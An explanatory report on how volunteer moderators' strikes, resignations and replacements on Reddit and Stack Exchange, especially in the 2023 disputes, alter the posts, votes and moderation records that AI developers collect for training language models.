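# How the Departure of Volunteer Moderators Changes the Data AI Is Trained On

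## Volunteer moderation and the records that AI developers collect

A volunteer moderator is an unpaid member of an online community who can remove posts, ban users and enforce the community's rules. Volunteers moderate Reddit's forums and the question-and-answer sites of the Stack Exchange network, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Wikipedia's volunteer administrators do similar work. AI developers train language models on what people write on these sites, and sometimes on how readers vote and what moderators remove. If moderators stop work or leave over a dispute with a site's owner, the data that developers collect afterwards can differ from what they collected before.

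Reddit alone has more than 100,000 communities, all with volunteer moderators, according to *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year* (Pringle, 2026). *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) reported that in 2015 the site had nearly 150,000 moderator positions across some 52,000 active communities, though one person could hold several.

### What moderators do

Each Reddit community, or subreddit, has its own team of moderators. Much of their work leaves no public trace, so Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) gathered private moderator logs from 126 subreddits for *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*. The logs contained 64 kinds of action, including removing and approving posts and comments, banning and muting users, labelling posts, locking discussions and editing the written rules.

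Bots, meaning programs that act through a moderator's account, performed 73% of the logged actions. The best known is AutoModerator, which removes posts that match patterns set by the human team. On an average day across the sample, bots removed about 7,200 posts and comments and approved about 220. Human moderators removed about 2,300, approved nearly 2,200, and handled most of the bans. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed roughly nine in ten comments on arrival, and the moderators then reviewed them by hand and restored the ones they wanted. If those moderators stopped work and the bot kept running, almost all of the discussion would presumably disappear, though this is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not study strikes.

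Reddit has since added Rules Hub, a tool that relies less on fixed patterns and that the company had tested in over 700 communities by August 2026. It uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule, and moderators choose whether suspected violations are sent to them for review or removed automatically. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, notes that whoever wrote an AutoModerator rule may have disappeared from the subreddit years ago. After moderators leave, their rules can therefore keep affecting what stays up, with nobody to revise them.

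### Who gives moderators their power

On Reddit, existing moderators appoint new ones. Some teams invite an active member, while others run formal applications. Matias describes a subreddit that received 600 applications and shortlisted 60 people for interview. A few teams hold elections, but they have to build their own voting systems because Reddit provides none. Only a more senior moderator of the same subreddit or Reddit's staff can dismiss a moderator.

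Stack Exchange spreads the power more widely. Users earn reputation points when others value their contributions, and the points unlock tools. Under the rules in Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), a user with 15 points can flag a post, one with 2,000 can edit any question or answer, one with 3,000 can vote to close a question, and one with 10,000 can vote to delete it. Each site also elects moderators, who have more power. Stack Exchange's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?* says that they serve for life unless they resign or, very rarely, are removed. It also says that a single moderator's vote to close or delete takes effect at once, while ordinary users' votes must reach a threshold. Moderators can also suspend users.

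If a subreddit's entire moderation team leaves, nobody else there has its powers until someone appoints successors. On Stack Exchange, however, experienced users can keep closing and deleting posts after the elected moderators stop, unless those users stop too. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the network's 2023 strike, found that ordinary contributors joined the moderators in withholding work.

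### Text, votes and decisions

A community's records consist of text, votes and moderation decisions. The text includes posts, comments, questions and answers. Readers vote these up or down, and the site adds the votes into a score, which it often uses to choose what to show first. Moderation decisions include removals, approvals, locks and bans.

Some of these records are much more visible to outsiders than others. A removed comment on Reddit is replaced by the word "[removed]", so a collector may learn that moderators acted but not what the comment said. Approvals and bans are almost invisible. In half of the subreddits that Li and colleagues studied, these hidden actions made up at least 43% of the human moderators' work. A dataset built from public pages therefore captures the results of moderation far more fully than the actions behind them.

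The group of users who vote also changes for reasons unrelated to disputes. Stack Overflow used to require 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. In 2025 it introduced "free votes", which are open to all users, including newcomers (Stack Overflow, 2025). Anyone who compares votes from before and after a walkout has to rule out changes like this one as the cause of any difference.

Pretraining data is the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict words. Developers gather it by crawling public pages, by downloading a data dump (a copy of a site's public posts that the site itself publishes) or through an API, the interface through which outside programs read a site or act on it. After developers filter the text, training adjusts the model to assign higher probability to the words that actually come next. What the model learns depends on which text is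 present and how much of it there is, so unremoved spam and missing answers can both affect it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, depended on text from Wikipedia editors and Reddit users, according to the moderator-log study, and Reddit now sells its data to OpenAI.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Developers often pay people to make these comparisons, but votes on a question-and-answer site are a cheaper substitute. The question becomes the prompt, two of its answers become the responses, and the answer with the higher score is marked as better. However, the voters may not have compared those two answers. Some may have seen only one, and an answer may have the higher score because it was posted first.

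A reward model is a model that scores responses. Developers train it on preference pairs until it tends to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. It can then score responses that no person has compared. Developers use the scores to guide a language model's further training, or to choose the highest-scoring of several answers the language model writes. A consistent slant in the pairs, such as one towards short and confident answers, can therefore spread to subjects that the original community never discussed.

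### Why a few people carry so much weight

Moderators are a small minority of a site's users, and most of the text and nearly all of the votes come from other people. Moderators have influence because they decide what those people see. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human*, explains how this works on AskHistorians, a subreddit for expert answers about history that she helps to moderate. The longer a comment has been up, the more upvotes it gathers and the more Reddit's ranking promotes it. A joke written in seconds can therefore have a large lead before a historian finishes writing a good answer. The team removes jokes, bare links and short replies to make room for careful answers.

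When moderators are active, a developer who collects such a thread gets the historian's answer and perhaps one rival of similar quality. Without moderators, the developer also gets the joke, with several hundred votes, and it may become the "better" half of a preference pair even though no voter has changed their mind. Gilbert's account is a practitioner's, and AskHistorians is unusually strict, so the effect is likely to be weaker in subreddits where moderators remove little.

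The work is also concentrated within teams. Li and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does an equal share and approaches 1 when one person does everything. The median among subreddits with at least ten human moderators was 0.74. In one large news subreddit, a single moderator did 72% of the work. The number of moderators who left can therefore be a very misleading measure, since losing one highly active moderator may affect a subreddit far more than losing nine inactive ones.

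Moderators are sometimes wrong. Gilbert admits that her team has banned real people it believed were bots. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, notes that users often contest their decisions. When moderators leave, their mistakes stop along with their good decisions, so whether the data gets worse on balance should be measured in each case.

### What the work is worth

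In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) used the same logs to estimate that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, and that this work was worth $3.4 million a year, or about 3% of the company's 2019 revenue.

The logs record when each action ended but not when it began. The researchers therefore used the gap between consecutive actions as the duration of the later one, provided the gap was no longer than 60 seconds. For isolated actions, they used the moderator's median time for that type of action. They then fitted a statistical model to data from 378 active moderators to estimate moderation time from publicly visible activity, such as the number of comments posted with a moderator's badge. Applying the model to all 21,522 active moderators they could identify on Reddit gave the estimate of 466 hours a day.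 They valued this time at $20 an hour, the median rate for US content moderators on the freelance marketplace UpWork, which comes to about $3.4 million a year (466 × 365 × $20).

The estimate of 466 hours a day is a lower bound. The logs do not cover replies to users' messages, arguments within the team over hard cases, or the writing of bots, and the study left out private subreddits. The timing method also undercounts, because a moderator who reads for ten minutes before removing a post gets credit only for the time a typical removal takes. Spread over all active moderators, the estimate comes to about 78 seconds each per day. A moderator of r/politics told the news site Context in 2023 that the job took around five hours on most days. Both figures can be true because teams share the work unevenly and the logs omit much of it.

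The estimate of 3.4 million dollars is not a minimum, although *The Gray Area* and Wu and colleagues both repeat it as one. Only the underlying estimate of 466 hours is a lower bound, and it is itself an extrapolation; a cross-check put the hours between 359 and 611. The 466 hours would cost 1.0 million dollars at the median wage of moderators in the Philippines, where large platforms employ many of them, and 4.4 million at the US mean wage. All three dollar figures price the labour at what replacements would charge, so they do not measure what well-kept discussions are worth to a company that trains models on them.

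The sum is not a wage claim either. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Pringle that moderators would probably turn down a salary because they value their independence. Wong has an obvious interest in saying so, but the moderators Matias interviewed in 2015 also insisted they were not seeking pay.

### Four ways to stop

News reports tend to run together several events that have different effects on the records.

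In a strike, moderators stop working but keep their positions and intend to return. They may close their communities to visitors, as the moderators of over 2,200 subreddits did in July 2015 and many did again in the larger blackout of 2023. A closed subreddit produces no new text. If moderators instead leave the site open, text keeps arriving and fewer people check it.

Moderators who resign give up the role permanently, but they may go on writing and voting as ordinary members. Burnout and turnover are common among moderators even without a dispute, so a researcher has to compare the number of resignations after a dispute with the usual rate.

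The company can also remove moderators who have not chosen to leave. In June 2023, the moderators of one subreddit recounted in Techdirt's *Reddit Experiments With Removing Mods, Blocking Attempts To Switch Subs To NSFW* (2023) how Reddit removed their entire team within minutes, without warning, during a protest in which they had changed the subreddit's settings. Whoever replaces a removed team may apply the rules quite differently.

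Migration means that members of a community move their activity to another site. After the 2023 protest, some subreddits moved to Lemmy and Kbin, smaller services that no single company controls. Their new text and votes are then on sites that a developer may not be collecting from. One moderator can go through several of these events, for example by striking in June, losing the position in July and writing on Lemmy by August.

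Researchers often describe such choices using terms from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is about what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain to try to change it (voice). Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them more likely to try voice first. Hirschman placed strikes "on the border between voice and exit". Wu and colleagues explain that a threat to leave is effective only if members have a workable alternative, and that volunteers often strike because they don't have one.

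Volunteers can also leave gradually without a dispute. Programmers asked 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) attributes the decline to both AI tools and years of strict moderation that turned newcomers away. A decline in posts after 2023 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a strike caused it.

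A governance dispute is a conflict between a community and the platform's owner over who makes the rules or controls the tools and data. Such a dispute can alter a language model only if several things happen in sequence. Some volunteers have to leave because of the dispute, and their departure has to change the site's text, votes or moderation decisions. A developer then has to collect the changed records, and the changes have to affect the model trained on them. The sequence can stop at any step. New moderators may take over within days, or a developer may keep using a copy of the site made before the dispute.

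## Reddit's protests of 2015 and 2023: who left and what changed

Reddit's moderators have twice closed thousands of subreddits at once to pressure the company. They won concessions in 2015, but in 2023 the company refused their demands and replaced some of the moderators who kept their subreddits closed. Researchers have measured one group of users' activity before and after the 2023 protest, but much less is known about what happened to the quality of the discussions.

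### The blackout of 2015

The first protest began in July 2015, after Reddit fired a popular employee. Moderators shut 2,278 subreddits and demanded better moderation tools and better coordination with the company. Matias was already working with moderators that summer. He wrote about the protest for the Social Media Collective, a research group at Microsoft, and judged it a success.

Matias studied why some subreddits joined the 2015 protest and most did not. The study combined long interviews with 13 moderators with a statistical model of 52,735 subreddits that had received at least one comment in June 2015. Matias also posted hypotheses in public Reddit threads, where users argued over whether the model described them fairly. Subreddits were more likely to join if their moderators had more work or riskier work, and if they had more moderators. Moderators who were active in forums about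 Reddit itself were also more likely to join, while those who participated more in their own subreddit's discussions were less likely to.

The subreddits that joined the 2015 blackout already differed from the rest in workload and team size, so their discussions might have taken a different course even without a protest. This could bias a difference-in-differences estimate of what a blackout does to a community. The method compares the before-and-after change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, and it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

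Very few users left Reddit over the 2015 dispute, according to earlier research summarised in *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) compares the 2015 and 2023 blackouts and describes how, by 2023, a loosely run niche site had become a global company with standardised rules. Schmitz and Samory see both protests as challenges to the company's attempts to increase its control.

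### The price of the API

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would start charging heavy users of its API, in large part because developers had been training language models on Reddit's comments for free. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit had no need to give that value away to some of the world's largest companies, as Fortune (2023) reported. The dispute that led moderators to stop work was therefore partly about training data.

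The new terms took effect on 1 July. A registered program could make up to 100 calls a minute for free, and beyond that Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 calls. This was a serious problem for the independent developers of alternative mobile apps for Reddit. The first of these apps appeared in 2009, seven years before the company released an official one. Christian Selig, who developed the most popular alternative, Apollo, estimated that it would owe about $20 million a year. At Reddit's price, that would cover about 83 billion calls a year, or roughly 250 a day for each of Apollo's 900,000 daily users. Huffman disputed the estimate, but Apollo and several other apps announced they would close.

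Many moderators used these apps for features that Reddit's own app lacked. Sarah Gilbert, an AskHistorians moderator and Cornell researcher, told Fortune (2023) that moderators also relied on outside archives of Reddit data, and that the official app did not work properly with screen readers for blind users.

Reddit said it could not keep subsidising other people's businesses. *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums* (Grantham-Philips, 2023) reports that Huffman put the infrastructure cost of supporting the apps at about $10 million a year. The company said that 98% of apps would still have free access, as would moderation bots, and that it had exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps. It also had a commercial motive, since the outside apps did not show Reddit's advertisements. Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* describes the policy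 as a way to move users to places where Reddit could earn money from them more easily.

Reddit also said that moderators took 93% of their actions on desktop or in its own apps. This conflicts with a common account of the protest, repeated in Rajamani's *The Reddit Blackout*, that moderators worked mainly through third-party apps. Reddit has the logs, so its figure is probably the better guide to the average action, but it is a weaker guide to how much moderators stood to lose. Li and colleagues found that a few people do most of the work in many subreddits, so the remaining 7% could include nearly all the actions of some very active moderators. The 93% presumably also includes bans made on Reddit's website after a moderator looked up the user's old posts in an outside archive.

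### Closing the subreddits

Moderators planned a 48-hour blackout for 12 June 2023, and some asked their members first. Du Plessis, in *Community Autonomy and Centralised Governance*, analysed 139 posts from nine subreddits and found that r/AskReddit and r/webdev held votes on whether to join, while r/technology asked for opinions. Some members doubted that a two-day closure would achieve anything.

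By 10:15 a.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2023, nearly 7,200 subreddits had closed, according to *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (Morris, 2023). The number reached almost 9,000 that week. That was under a tenth of Reddit's active subreddits, but it included some of the largest. On 14 June, r/funny, with over 40 million subscribers, was still closed, as were r/Music and r/science, with over 30 million each (Fortune, 2023). More than 4,000 remained closed on 16 June. On 22 June, more than a third of the subreddits that had closed were still closed, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

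Members did not always agree with their moderators. The moderators of r/Philadelphia closed their subreddit the day after a stretch of I-95 collapsed in the city, when residents wanted news. They later polled members, who voted about 6 to 1 to reopen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Members of some other subreddits were more supportive. The moderators of r/photography told The Verge, in a report that TechYes reproduces, that every response they received had encouraged them to join the protest. Members of r/harrypotter voted to stay closed, but the moderators concluded that Reddit would not allow it, according to TweakTown's *Reddit is pressuring subreddits to reopen by replacing moderators and it's working*.

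### Threats and replacements

On 15 June a Reddit employee explained how the company would handle closed subreddits. If a whole team wanted to stop moderating, Reddit would invite new moderators. If at least one member wanted to continue, Reddit would keep that person and remove those who didn't, so one moderator could end up in charge of a subreddit that the rest of the team had voted to close. The employee cited Rule 4 of Reddit's code of conduct for moderators, but The Verge's reporter did not find this policy there, according to the copy of the article on TechYes.

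Reddit denied that it was punishing protesters. "If mods abandon a community, we find new mods," it told the Associated Press, and it said it had not written these rules to limit protests. It also had an argument on behalf of ordinary members, because a closed subreddit shuts out people who want to use it and may never have supported the protest. Moderators found it hard to tell whether Reddit was enforcing an old rule or breaking a strike. A Reddit employee told the moderators of r/homeimprovement that the subreddit could not stay closed and asked whether any of them would help reopen it.

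Most teams gave in before Reddit acted, but others did not. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that Reddit replaced moderators of large subreddits with people it had chosen. One of these subreddits was r/malefashionadvice, which had over 5 million subscribers and was for a time the largest still closed. Its moderators had been directing members to Discord and Substack. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes Over One of the Biggest Protesting Subreddits* recounts that after Reddit took over, it reopened the subreddit for reading but let only certain users post. The press reports describe individual cases and give no total for the moderators Reddit removed, so it is hard to say how common replacement was.

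### How many users left

The fullest measurement of departures is by Waltenberger and colleagues, who studied users of six of the alternative apps (Apollo, Sync, Boost, Reddit is Fun, Infinity and Joey). Reddit's data does not show which app someone posted from, but each app had its own subreddit for bug reports and feature suggestions. The researchers therefore counted anyone who started a thread in an app's subreddit between January and November 2023 as a user of that app. They identified 9,125 people this way and collected all 5.36 million comments these people made anywhere on Reddit in the same period.

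They compared February to May with August to November, leaving out June and July, when the protest and the shutdown disrupted activity on Reddit. They made the same comparison for all users of the ten large subreddits most popular with the app users, including r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/technology.

| Daily average | Feb–May 2023 | Aug–Nov 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active app users | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
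| Comments by app users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active users among those who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Comments by those who had threatened to leave | 463 | 273 | −41% |
| Active users in ten large subreddits | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4% |

The timing strongly suggests that the shutdown caused much of the fall among app users. On 30 June, the last day the apps worked, 331 people in the sample made their final comment, compared with about six on a usual day. Losses varied by app, from 13% of daily active users for Infinity to 34% for Reddit is Fun.

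People who had threatened to leave were much more likely to do so than other app users. Waltenberger and colleagues identified them by searching for keywords and checking the matches by hand, counting only clear threats. The group was small, with about 75 active on an average day before the protest.

In the ten large subreddits, the difference was well within normal variation (p = .738; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four). The number of first-time commenters also did not rise unusually after 1 July, as it might have if many people had deleted their accounts and returned under new names.

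Waltenberger and colleagues think most people stayed because switching apps was much easier than switching sites. They also argue that moderators drove the protest and made users' anger look greater than it was. The r/Philadelphia vote fits this second claim, but the responses in r/photography do not. The researchers worked from activity records and did not ask anyone why they stayed or left, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

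### What the activity figures can and cannot show

Waltenberger and colleagues measured a 22% fall in the number of app users active on an average day, which they describe as 22% of app users permanently leaving Reddit. But someone who used to comment daily and now comments every other day lowers that average without leaving. For the same reason, the 45% figure is not a count of people who carried out their threats.

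The study also had no comparison group of similar users who had never relied on the apps. Before the shutdown, six people a day in the sample posted their final comment. At that rate, about 1,100 people, or 12% of the sample, would have stopped within half a year anyway, although new or returning users may have made up for them. On the other hand, the sample understates departures because it includes people who first posted in an app's subreddit after the shutdown, often to complain about missing features, and who by definition had not left.

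The finding for the ten large subreddits rules out a mass exodus but not a small loss. Daily numbers there varied so much that the published averages are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.6% to a rise of about 1.8%. Waltenberger and colleagues note that losing even 1 or 2% of users could set off further departures, and a loss of that size could have gone undetected. The researchers also compared spring with autumn, which weakens the comparison for the four subreddits about sport, where activity follows the season.

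A small loss could still matter if the people who left wrote an unusually large share of the good material. *Reddit's blackout*, a commentary from UTS, raises this possibility, noting that a small group writes much of what everyone else reads. The data gives some reason to doubt that the users who left were the most prolific. Comments fell proportionally less than active users did, so the average active app user wrote slightly more after the shutdown (5.7 comments a day) than before it (5.3). However, comment counts don't measure quality, so they can't show how much of the good material came from the users who left.

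The study could not detect a decline in moderation. When moderators stop removing spam, the number of comments goes up, so a subreddit could have lost its entire moderation team and still have looked stable in these figures. The study did not look at votes or removals, or identify which of the 9,125 people were moderators.

### Changes inside the subreddits

The clearest example of a change in rules is r/DIY, a home-improvement subreddit with over 20 million subscribers, which reopened on 22 June. One of its moderators wrote that the team was reopening it because they feared Reddit's appointees would not care about it as much. In the same post, the moderator announced that users would no longer have to do basic research before asking a question, and that the subreddit was lowering its standard for what counted as spam. According to The Verge's report, which TechYes reproduces, the changes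 undid many rules meant to improve quality and brought the subreddit closer to Reddit's general requirements.

A developer who collected posts from r/DIY after that date would probably have found more promotion and more questions whose answers were easy to find, though nobody seems to have measured this. The existing moderators loosened the rules and kept their positions, so a count of departures would not have shown the change. This is also a single case, and the new rules may not have lasted.

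Some subreddits protested by reopening with rules that made them useless. In r/pics, r/aww and r/videos, which together had more than 91 million subscribers, members voted to allow only posts featuring the television comedian John Oliver. The last of these large protests had ended by early August, according to Slashdot's *Are the Reddit Protests Over?* Du Plessis also describes video subreddits that switched to text only. Text and votes from these subreddits in the summer of 2023 are a poor record of what their members normally liked, because upvotes on a picture of Oliver mostly showed support for the protest.

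The closures also left gaps in the record. Rajamani downloaded 29,229 posts from r/SocialAnxiety for 2023 and found none from the days of the blackout. Either no posts from those days survived, or the download tool could not retrieve posts from when the subreddit was private. A two-day gap hardly matters to a developer with several years of Reddit data, but a change in the rules can affect every post for years.

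Subreddits also change their rules without a strike. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) measured how often this happened in 316 mostly large subreddits that had gone through a public conflict about their moderators. It compared snapshots from 2020 to 2022, taken about 37 days apart on average. A rule had changed in 10% of these intervals, and a moderator had joined or left in 31%. It would therefore not have been unusual if a tenth of the protesting subreddits had changed a rule in the month after they reopened.

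Smith and Hill also tested whether members could bring about changes in rules or moderators by leaving or by complaining. They counted members as having left if they posted at least three times a week for six weeks and then not at all for three weeks. Leaving barely affected the predicted chance of a change, which was 32% when no active members left and 33% when 2.2% did. Complaints were a much better predictor. The chance was 22% with 0.1 negative comments about the moderators per day and 38% with 1.23. These are correlations, and severe conflicts may have caused both the complaints and the changes. The complaints were also about moderators, whereas in 2023 moderators were in conflict with the company. Even so, the results suggest that ordinary users who left after the protest would not have caused many rule changes by leaving; in r/DIY, the pressure came from Reddit.

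How well new moderators replace the old ones probably depends on who they are. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments that mentioned moderators, all from 2020 and the first half of 2021. Members spoke better of their moderators after the team added someone who was already active in the subreddit and stayed active. A long-standing member who volunteered to take over might have that advantage, but an outsider whom Reddit appointed in a hurry would not.

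Moderators' popularity is an imperfect guide to quality, though. Weld and colleagues also found that in most kinds of subreddit, but not in news subreddits, members spoke worse of their moderators where more content was removed. Where removals were 3 percentage points higher, the negative share of comments about moderators was 9 points higher. A replacement team that removed less might therefore please its members while letting through material the old team would have kept out.

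No published study appears to have compared toxicity, removals or the quality of answers before and after Reddit replaced a subreddit's moderators. Rajamani calls the effects of the blackout on people who seek support on Reddit "unexplored", and has planned a before-and-after comparison of six subreddits that took part and six that did not. That comparison would cover the effects of closing a subreddit, not of replacing its moderators. A study of replacement would need a list of the affected subreddits, the date of each takeover, and a comparison group of subreddits that had similar trends beforehand but kept their moderators.

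Reddit has since made this kind of protest much harder, though moderators can still stop working. Under rules from 2024, moderators must ask the company before they make a public subreddit private or label it "not safe for work", unless it has under 5,000 members or is less than 30 days old, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit takes steps to avoid user blackouts, protecting ad space* (2024). The company is also restricting its API further, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

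## The Stack Exchange moderators' strike of 2023

On 5 June 2023, a week before the Reddit blackout, volunteer moderators across the Stack Exchange network stopped work in protest after the company told them to leave most AI-generated answers alone. The dispute could change the network's data because routine upkeep stopped, and AI-generated answers that moderators used to delete could stay on the sites, where AI developers would collect them.

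### The dismissal of 2019

On 27 September 2019 the company removed Monica Cellio, a well-known moderator, from her positions without warning. Days later an employee told The Register that Cellio had violated the code of conduct. The company's chief technology officer apologised on 6 October, according to the timeline in a former employee's *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023). Wu and colleagues report that multiple moderators resigned in protest, but do not say how many.

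That December the company and Cellio reached a legal agreement that largely kept both from discussing the matter. Some moderators were preparing a strike by February 2020, but it never happened. The former employee gives much of the credit to Teresa Dietrich, a newly hired executive who announced progress towards a reconciliation. Moderators had complained about having to enforce new rules they had no chance to comment on, and the company agreed to policy changes designed to prevent mass resignations.

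Dietrich left in April 2023, and the company laid off about a tenth of its staff on 10 May. It introduced another sudden rule that month, and moderators organised a strike in response. In *Special thanks to Mithical*, the moderator who drafted the strike letter recalls that the organisers reused the software from a 2019 open letter.

### Two versions of an AI policy

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many newcomers pasted its answers into Stack Overflow to gain reputation points quickly. Moderators introduced a temporary ban on these answers in December. The company supported the ban on its help pages, explaining that ChatGPT's answers were so convincing that the signs readers normally rely on often failed to reveal serious errors. If so, a high score on an answer from those months is weaker evidence than usual that the answer is correct.

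Under the ban, moderators could suspend people for up to 30 days for a first offence. The company also made new users wait 30 minutes between posts, up from three.

The developer news site DevClass reported that on 29 May 2023, a public holiday in the United States, moderators received messages in their chat rooms directing them to a new instruction in a private forum. On 30 May the company released a public version, which asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for posting AI text and not to rely on guesses based on writing style or behaviour. The company said this standard would have excluded most of the suspensions issued until then.

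Moderators objected that the private version of the policy went much further, though they could not reveal its contents. That version, which the company released in August, had required moderators to ignore or decline users' flags about ChatGPT content.

The strike's own effect is hard to isolate because the new policy took effect a week earlier. Under that policy, many AI answers would have stayed up in June even if every moderator had kept working, so comparing Stack Overflow's text from April and June measures the combined effect of the policy and the strike.

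### Could moderators recognise AI text?

The company argued that moderators were suspending many innocent people. Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president of community, published the supporting data in *GPT on the platform* after the strike began.

Staff had tested a detector from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 500 random answers posted before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a mistake. The detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1. It wrongly flagged about 18% of the answers with a cut-off of 0.5, and about 8% with a cut-off of 0.9. The company wanted no more than 2%. The detector met that standard only at a cut-off of 0.9975, where the sample was too small to give a reliable rate.

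Beaudette also based an argument on suspensions among people who posted at least three answers in a week. The share suspended within three weeks rose from 0.4% before the ban to 6.6% afterwards. If all these suspensions were correct and each person had posted exactly three AI answers, Stack Overflow should have been receiving at least 330 AI answers a week. The company estimated only 70 to 100.

That estimate came from the drafts the site saves automatically while people type. Someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it on the site, so an unusually high number of answers with few drafts suggests AI use. The method cannot identify individual AI answers, and it may miss people who edit AI text after pasting it in. In late June, one of the strikers' negotiators reported that the company's side had accepted that its internal estimates were inaccurate,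 though by less than moderators believed.

Only 32% of the people in the group with the rising suspension rate, those who posted three or more answers in a given week, had posted that many in any of the previous eight weeks. A newcomer who pasted in five ChatGPT answers in one afternoon would belong to this group, so correct enforcement would also have raised its suspension rate. Beaudette conceded that the share of false positives might still be small, and described the staff behind the analysis as "engineers and community managers, not scientists".

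The company also suspected that moderators' methods were biased for or against residents of particular countries. People writing in a second language were most at risk, because a detector can score an answer much the same whether they used a language model only to correct their English or to write the whole answer.

Moderators agreed that detectors were unreliable and said that, for that reason, they had never used them as the main evidence. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator, told DevClass that the team mostly combined patterns in users' behaviour with other techniques. Zoe added that the company had shown the detectors were biased without showing the suspensions were wrong.

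This is a strong reply to the detector test, which measured a tool's errors on single answers, but a weaker one to Beaudette's report that staff who reviewed appeals often could not find grounds for a suspension, which almost never happened with other offences. Neither side had measured how often moderators were wrong, and moderators kept their methods secret so that users could not evade them.

AI developers lose a human answer when one is removed by mistake, and they train on machine-written text when an AI answer is missed. Early in 2023 the company counted about 700 AI answers a week, or 2.5% of the total, which implies roughly 28,000 answers a week. At that volume, 100 AI answers a week would be 0.4% of the total and 330 would be 1.2%. These shares are small, but both figures come from a period when moderators were still suspending people, and more users may have pasted in AI text once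 they knew it would probably stay up.

### What the strikers stopped doing

The strikers stopped closing posts, deleting posts and flagging answers, among other tasks, according to Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*. *June 5 strike*, a call to join the strike posted on the network's astronomy site, also asked supporters to stop voting. It told them not to sabotage the sites and noted disagreement over whether they should stop posting too.

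The table lists the probable effect of each stoppage, inferred from how the tools work. Nobody appears to have measured these effects for the strike as a whole.

| Work withheld | What it normally does | Record it would alter |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Alert moderators to bad posts; enough spam flags delete a post automatically | Bad posts stay in the public text for longer |
| Close votes | Stop a question from receiving answers | Fewer questions carry a "closed" label, and unclear or repeated ones gather more answers |
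| Delete votes | Take a post out of public view | The public text includes posts that would otherwise be missing |
| Review queues | Bring posts that need a decision to experienced users | Edits, closures and deletions come late or never |
| SmokeDetector | Finds likely spam and flags it within minutes | Spam stays in the public text for longer |
| Upvotes and downvotes | Set each post's score | Scores come from fewer voters, and from a different mix of them |

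A volunteer group called Charcoal built and runs SmokeDetector, a spam-detection bot. Charcoal announced that the bot would stay off until the company dropped its AI policy. The volunteers controlled SmokeDetector themselves, unlike Reddit's AutoModerator, so they could withdraw it along with their own work.

### How many moderators took part

Zoe told DevClass in the first days of the strike that 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 active moderators had joined, "if I've counted correctly". Zoe thought the remaining nine had no chance of keeping up with the flags.

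IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reported that the strike letter had well over 1,100 signatures by 9 June, including those of more than 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Shortly afterwards, the strikers put the number of moderators at 113. The company first put participation at 11%, or about 59 moderators, and called this a small number. It later told IT Brew that the figure was 22%, or about 118 moderators, close to the strikers' count.

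Even the higher percentage probably understates how much moderation stopped. Mithical told IT Brew that the signatories included most or all of the network's most active moderation teams. Mithical was a striker, but the claim fits the uneven division of labour that Li and colleagues found on Reddit. Some moderators on the network's mathematics site still hadn't signed after four weeks, but none of the site's moderators was doing any significant moderating.

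### Spam and unanswered flags

Before the strike, SmokeDetector usually got spam off Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, within five minutes, according to a supporter of the strike there. Mithical told IT Brew that during the strike, spam often stayed up for half an hour or more, until staff acted or enough users flagged it. Both figures come from the strikers' side and may cover different sites, so the comparison is only rough.

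The amount of this spam that reached a developer would have depended on when the developer collected the posts. Suppose spammers post ten messages an hour. If each lasts five minutes, a copy of the site made at a random moment contains, on average, fewer than one spam message (10 × 5/60 ≈ 0.8). If each lasts half an hour, the copy contains an average of five. Five spam messages are negligible in a data dump with millions of posts. However, a program that fetches every new post ten minutes after it appears would have missed most of the spam before the strike and collected most of it during the strike.

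Posts that nobody went back to deal with could have a more lasting effect. After four weeks, the mathematics site had more than 500 flags waiting for a moderator, and the moderator who reported the figure had never seen so many. A user replied that they had noticed no sign of the strike outside the site's discussion pages. Both accounts are plausible, since a reader who arrives from a search engine usually lands on an old, well-maintained answer and rarely sees the flagged posts.

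The strike probably harmed larger sites more. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a smaller site could cope with five days without moderation, while Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. The backlog also outlasted the negotiations. In early August, one of the strikers' negotiators warned users that moderators could take a long time to handle new flags about AI text because so many older flags were already waiting. Some posts from June may therefore have appeared in several data dumps before anyone reviewed them.

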